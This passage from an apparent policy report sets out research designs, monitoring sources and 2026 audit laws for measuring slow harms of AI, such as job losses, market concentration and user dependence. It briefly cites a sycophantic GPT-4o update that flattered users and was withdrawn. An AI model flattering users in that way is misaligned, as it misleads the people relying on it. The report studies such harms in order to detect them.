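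Such a trial needs more people, because employees at one site resemble each other. They have the same managers and customers, so the hundredth person adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-site correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between sites. If each site has *m* people and the correlation is *ρ*, the required number of people rises by a factor of

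1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 100 people per site and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each group then needs about 4,700 people instead of 1,570, which means 47 sites per group and 94 in all.

| Design for detecting 0.1 standard deviations | People per group | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of individuals | 1,570 | None |
| Sites of 100 people | 4,700 | 47 |
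| Sites of 1,000 people | 33,000 | 33 |
| Sites of 100 people, of whom only 35% use the product | 38,000 | 380 |

Choosing larger sites helps little. Making each site ten times as large reduces the number of sites needed only from 47 to 33, and no size would bring it below about 32. Low use is a more serious problem. If only 35% of employees use the assistant, an effect of 0.1 on each user averages only 0.035 across the site, and the trial needs about eight times as many people.

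Few developers could recruit 94 comparable workplaces for the trial, and the employers who volunteered might be unusually keen on AI. A company would probably not reorganise its departments within four months. The trial would also miss losses outside its sites, such as when a competitor with no assistant loses customers.

### Varying the share of people who get help

Researchers can measure losses to other people by randomising twice, first across areas and then within them. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French programme that offered intensive job-search help to graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. (A journal published the study in 2013.)

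They first divided the country's participating regions into 235 local job markets and randomly assigned each a share of job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would receive the offer. Nearly 30,000 job seekers took part, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

People without an offer in programme areas competed for jobs with people who had one, while people in the 0% areas did not. Comparing these two groups shows how the programme affected those it left out.

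| Comparison after eight months | Difference in long-term employment |
|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help in programme areas, compared with people in 0% areas | −2.1 percentage points |
| People offered help, compared with people in 0% areas | About +0.4 percentage points |

An ordinary trial would have reported only the first result, an apparent gain that came mostly from the losses of people who were not offered help. By twelve months, even the difference between people in the same areas had disappeared.

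The estimate of −2.1 points is uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level. In the most competitive job markets, the loss was 7.7 points. Crépon and colleagues could not show that losses grew with the share of people offered help, possibly because even 235 areas were too few. They also had no data on losses among less educated job seekers, who were not eligible but may have wanted the same jobs.

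A developer could use the same design for an AI assistant for small businesses. It would vary the share of businesses offered the assistant from 0% to 100% across towns, then compare businesses without it in towns where 75% were offered it with businesses in towns where none were. The difference would show how many customers and jobs businesses without the assistant lost when most of their rivals had it. The design would fail for translators or programmers, because they compete for work worldwide and no town would be a separate market.

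### Staged release with random delays

Companies already release some models in stages, but they choose who goes first. For example, comparing OpenAI's "trusted partners" for GPT-5.6 with everyone else would reveal little about the model's harms, because the two groups already differed before the release. If a developer randomized the order in which places got a model, those still waiting for it would be a fair comparison group.

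In the late 1990s, Mexico's government staggered the start of Progresa, a programme of cash payments to poor families. It randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start first, and the others joined about a year and a half later. Until then, researchers could compare the two groups.

An AI developer could release a product in half of a country's towns in January and in the other half in May. The comparison would cover ordinary users as well as volunteers, and enough people to study rare harms. If each half had ten million people and a medical emergency normally affected 1 in 100,000 over four months, about 100 cases would occur in the towns still without the product. A doubling to 200 in the towns with it would be clear if hospitals in both halves recorded cases the same way. Varying the share of people with access in each town would also help measure losses to people without it.

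Delaying release in one half of a country by four months would cost the developer $200 million in revenue if users there would have brought in $50 million a month. Competitors could also win some of those customers permanently, and people would wait longer for the product's benefits.

Random delays have scientific limits too. People in waiting towns may use a rival's model, and the comparison would then show only how the new product differs from its rivals. They may also get access to the new model through a friend or by disguising their location. Four months may be too short to detect gradual effects. For example, the employment gap among young US workers grew by an average of less than two percentage points every four months.

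The developer could cancel the second stage if it found a serious harm, unless it had already published the model's weights.

### Whether results arrive too late

Developers can object that a four-month trial may end after they have replaced the model. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that studies with people can take months to plan, run and analyse, and warn that repeating them too often could halt evaluation. For example, a developer might release a new model every three months and start a four-month trial on the day it releases model A. If the analysis takes another month, model B will have been on sale for two months when the results are ready, and model C will be due in one.

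The results could still inform the release of C if A and C share the feature that causes the harm. A trial of a human-sounding voice, for example, may remain relevant when the developer puts a more capable model behind the same voice. This inference requires several assumptions:

- The harm comes from the shared feature and does not depend on how capable the model is.
- People use the new model for similar purposes and for about as long.
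- No other change strengthens or cancels the effect.
- The people in the trial resemble the new model's users, and have similar alternatives to it.

The results of a trial may not apply to later versions of a model. A reassuring trial of GPT-4o before OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, would have been a poor guide to the updated version. Developers could check whether the results still apply by giving both versions the same short tests and comparing how long people use them. A large difference would be a reason to run another trial.

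Researchers could also design trials that continue when a new model replaces the old one. They could randomly assign people to have a feature such as long-term memory switched on or off, then let both groups move to each new model as it came out. Such a trial would measure the feature's average effect across several models. It could not show which model was responsible for the effect, but it could help a developer decide whether to keep the feature.

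Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's effect from its benchmark scores. Their method fits a formula to earlier models that researchers have already tested with people:

predicted effect = *β*₁ × score on benchmark 1 + *β*₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

The weights *β* describe how changes in each score have correlated with changes in the effect. A developer would run a new trial with people as an occasional check, or when the predicted effect exceeded a limit set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues developed the idea to predict how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, but it could in principle apply to loneliness or dependence.

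There is too little data so far to fit such a formula well. In one series of studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, participants tried to reconstruct a virus. Their scores with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as without a model. Three results can suggest a trend, but they are too few to establish the weights for several benchmarks. The forecast would also be least reliable for a model that scored much higher than any before it, which is the kind of model for which a developer would most need a forecast. For slow harms, someone would first have to run enough long trials to learn which short measures predict them.

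### Which harms each design covers

In the table, "partly" means that a design could reveal some of the harm under favourable conditions.

| Design | Job displacement | Market concentration | Shared errors | Changes in users | Effects that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecasts | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only |
| Simulated people | No | No | No | Ideas to test | No |
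| Simulated markets | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Testers from affected groups | No | No | No | Early signs only | No |
| Trials of individuals | No | No | No | Yes, during the trial | No |
| Trials of whole workplaces | Partly, at those sites | No | Partly, at those sites | Yes, during the trial | No |
| Varied shares across areas | Partly, in local markets | Partly, in local markets | Partly | Yes, during the trial | No |
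| Random delays in release | Partly, in local markets | Partly, in local markets | Partly | Yes, until the last group joins | Partly, if the developer can still stop |
| **Still uncovered** | Losses that take years or spread across countries | Control of national and global markets | Failures that strike every region at once | Effects that begin after the trial | Effects that appear only after everyone has access |

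## What has to be measured after release, and who can act on it?

Some effects of AI appear only after everyone has access to it, so researchers have to look for them after release. This requires records of how people use AI and of what happens to them, their employers and their markets. Developers hold most of the usage records, statistical agencies hold many of the outcome records, and hardly anyone can combine the two.

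### Developers' records of use

Anthropic's Economic Index, which counts the work tasks people bring to Claude, relies on Clio, a system that lets the company study conversations without its staff reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model labels each group, for example "fixing errors in a website". Clio drops groups that contain too few people and finally checks for labels that could still identify someone.

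*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the index as an example of research on how AI's benefits and harms spread through society. But a developer's records don't show what happens after a conversation ends. If requests to draft contracts doubled, Anthropic could see the increase but not whether law firms had hired fewer trainees or taken on more clients.

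OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025, written with outside economists. The study used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. It covered only consumer accounts, so it left out the accounts employers buy for their staff, where effects on jobs may be largest.

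Both companies also choose what to publish and when. Their figures would be more useful for finding harms that develop slowly if the companies followed the same consenting users for a year or more and asked them about their work, skills and friendships.

### Incident reports

Public databases of AI incidents collect news stories and reports from volunteers. Like doctors' reports of side effects, they can reveal a new problem but not how common it is. If one chatbot has 100 million users and 200 reported incidents, and another has 5 million users and 50 incidents, the second has a quarter as many reports but five times as many per user. Even the per-user rates may mislead, because journalists write more about famous products.

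Some developers are now legally required to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

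A biased hiring tool might be reportable in the EU, but a gradual fall in hiring would not fit any of these reporting systems. A five-year decline in trainee jobs could not be reported in Illinois, for example, because a report there must give the date of the incident and the decline has no single date. Raman and colleagues similarly criticize the EU's Code of Practice for focusing more on "serious incidents and malfunctions" than on the combined effect of many biased outputs.

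*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If so, the choice of what to report matters a great deal, because California's legislators will learn most about the harms the law already names.

### Labour and business surveys

Official surveys cover people and firms whether or not they use a particular developer's product. The US Census Bureau, for example, regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. But a firm answers "yes" whether one person uses a chatbot or the firm has handed a whole department's work to a chatbot.

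The main US household survey covers about 60,000 households a month. That is enough to estimate national unemployment but not to follow young bookkeepers in one state. Payroll records cover many more people, but they don't show who uses AI.

Danish researchers got around this problem by linking workers' answers about chatbots to official records of their pay and hours. Other countries could do the same if they added a few questions to existing surveys, such as which tasks a firm has given to AI and whether it still hires trainees for them. They need to add these questions early, because nobody can collect an accurate baseline later.

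### Access for outside researchers

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that a company's own teams can examine a model's internal workings and training, while independent researchers can typically only send it questions and study the answers. It adds that audits of large-scale effects often have to follow those effects over time.

Better access to the model would do little for such an audit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. For slow harms, the most valuable access might be to a list of customers. A researcher who knew which 200 hospitals had bought a model, and when, could compare their results with those of other hospitals. Raman and colleagues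 recommend that model suppliers disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outsiders to do this kind of research.

Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a harm. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than others. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both claims can be true of the same data, so a regulator could not have used the data to settle the dispute unless it had chosen a measure in advance.

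### Which developer caused an effect?

Even a well-measured effect can be impossible to attribute to one developer. Suppose employers cut 1,000 trainee posts because of AI, and three developers supply them with similar models. If only the largest developer withdrew its model, most of its customers would switch to the other two, and perhaps 50 posts would return. Withdrawing only the second developer's model might restore 30, and withdrawing only the third's might restore 20. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but withdrawing all three would restore 1,000 posts, compared with a total of 100 for the three separate effects.

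Courts faced a related problem with DES, the hormone that harmed the daughters of women who took it. Many daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue several manufacturers at once, with each liable in proportion to its share of the market.

Market shares were a reasonable guide because the companies sold the same compound. AI models differ, and one with a small share could cause most of a particular harm. With job losses, an employer's decision also comes between the model and the harm. For harms to individual users, companies could at least record which version each customer used and when, so that researchers can compare versions later.

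### A comparison between places

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a technology by comparing places that got it at different times. Facebook, for example, started at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the public in September 2006.

Suppose the share of students reporting depression rose from 20% to 24% at colleges that had just received Facebook, and from 18% to 20% at colleges still waiting for it. The rise at the waiting colleges is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so subtracting it from the rise at the other colleges leaves an effect of two percentage points. This method assumes that without Facebook the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years.

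Three economists applied a more elaborate version of this method to real surveys. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on average, slightly less than the 0.1 used earlier to plan a trial. They could do this because American colleges had been surveying their students' health since 2000, before Facebook existed. Their study came out in 2022, too late to influence how Facebook spread.

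Facebook did not choose colleges at random, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial with random delays. But this kind of study is much easier to arrange. Developers could help with little effort by publishing when each product or feature reached each country, school district or large customer. Researchers have already used differences in availability to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

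### What can a finding lead to?

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days because the fault was in a product it controlled, but no developer can reverse a change in hiring this way. The table lists who could respond to some of the effects that monitoring might find.

| Finding | Who can act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new version gives dangerous advice | The developer | Withdraw or retrain it |
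| Employers hire fewer trainees | Labour and education ministries; employers | Pay part of trainees' wages; fund training places |
| Customers can't leave a dominant supplier | Competition authorities | Require products to work with rivals' |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Competition authorities; the companies using them | Investigate; change or remove the agents |
| Hiring tools reject the same people everywhere | Employers; anti-discrimination agencies | Add other ways to assess applicants; investigate bias |
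| Pupils write worse without a chatbot | Schools and education ministries | Change teaching and exams |
| Programmers stop answering questions in public | Nobody has clear responsibility | Pay for public archives |

The responses also need different amounts of proof. A developer needs to know that its own model is at fault before withdrawing it, but a labour ministry can help people who lose their jobs without knowing which model replaced them, or even whether AI did. For example, the US Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed people extra weeks of payments when unemployment in their state passes certain thresholds, whatever the cause. But the US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade required evidence that trade had contributed to their job losses.

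Governments could set similar thresholds for AI's effects. A ministry might commit to funding more training places if hiring of people under 25 in certain occupations fell by 10% in two years. Ministers could then act without waiting for economists to agree on the cause. They would sometimes spend money on a decline that AI hadn't caused, but the trainees would still benefit.

### Whether the audit schemes of 2026 cover these effects

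Lawmakers and companies set up several new forms of outside scrutiny in 2026, but none appears to require anyone to examine jobs, markets or gradual changes in users.

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits. According to Morrison Foerster, developers of the largest models must hire an auditor every year from January 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, which concern catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of these risks as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. An auditor could therefore correctly give a favourable report to a company whose products had displaced 100,000 workers.

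California's SB 813, signed on September 9, creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not define those risks, so an organisation could propose ways to measure job losses or dependence on chatbots, although no company has to hire a verification organisation. The state may consult labour and consumer groups, among others. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but others can take part.

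An early version of the bill was more specific. It named risks such as cyberattacks and "malign persuasion" and would have given developers of certified models some protection in court, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. It mainly governs who may audit. A 2025 version covered only audits required by other state laws, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so the registry alone would not have made any audit cover social effects.

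The voluntary White House accord of September 29 commits six companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that gain access to systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could add economic effects later.

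Evaluators who work inside a company, like Accenture's at Anthropic, might be best placed to study slow harms, because they could see usage records that outsiders can't. The public commitments do not appear to assign them this work. As the title of a Brookings article puts it, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Even with access, these evaluators need a question to answer and permission to publish the result.

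Governments may not need a new law to start evaluating AI systems after release. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US rules on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and government purchasing already provide a mandate for ongoing evaluation. For instance, a benefits office buying an AI assistant could measure its staff's errors and how well they work without the assistant, both before the purchase and every six months afterwards.

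### Privacy, cost and commercial secrecy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so monitoring these conversations could do harm. Counting groups of people instead of reading their conversations reduces the danger, but it also hides rare problems. If a system drops every group with fewer than 1,000 people, a harmful pattern affecting 400 people will disappear from the results or merge into a larger group.

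Studying individuals requires more sensitive data, because researchers have to link a person's use of AI to that person's health or employment. They could ask volunteers for permission, though volunteers may differ from other users. They could also leave the records where they are and run the analysis there, as the FDA's Sentinel system does with health records.

Monitoring also costs money. According to a comment quoted in a 2025 California Legislature analysis of AB 1405, coordinating responsibilities under the bill could raise costs. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already prepared for similar rules. Useful monitoring doesn't have to be expensive. Following 20,000 users at a hypothetical $100 each would cost $2 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. Raman and colleagues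 want lighter duties for companies with fewer resources.

Developers can also object that disclosing usage records and customer lists would help their competitors. Illinois legislators dealt with a similar objection to safety audits. The engrossed bill, which came before the version the governor signed, gives auditors unredacted documents but lets developers require on-site reading and restrict note-taking (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also lets developers remove trade secrets from the published report if they describe what they removed and why.

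Another option is to use statistical agencies, which already collect confidential sales and employment figures from competing firms and publish only totals. A developer could give such an agency its customer list, and the agency could match the list to payroll records without revealing any company's name. Other researchers would find it harder to check the results, so the agency would have to publish its methods and let approved researchers repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules.
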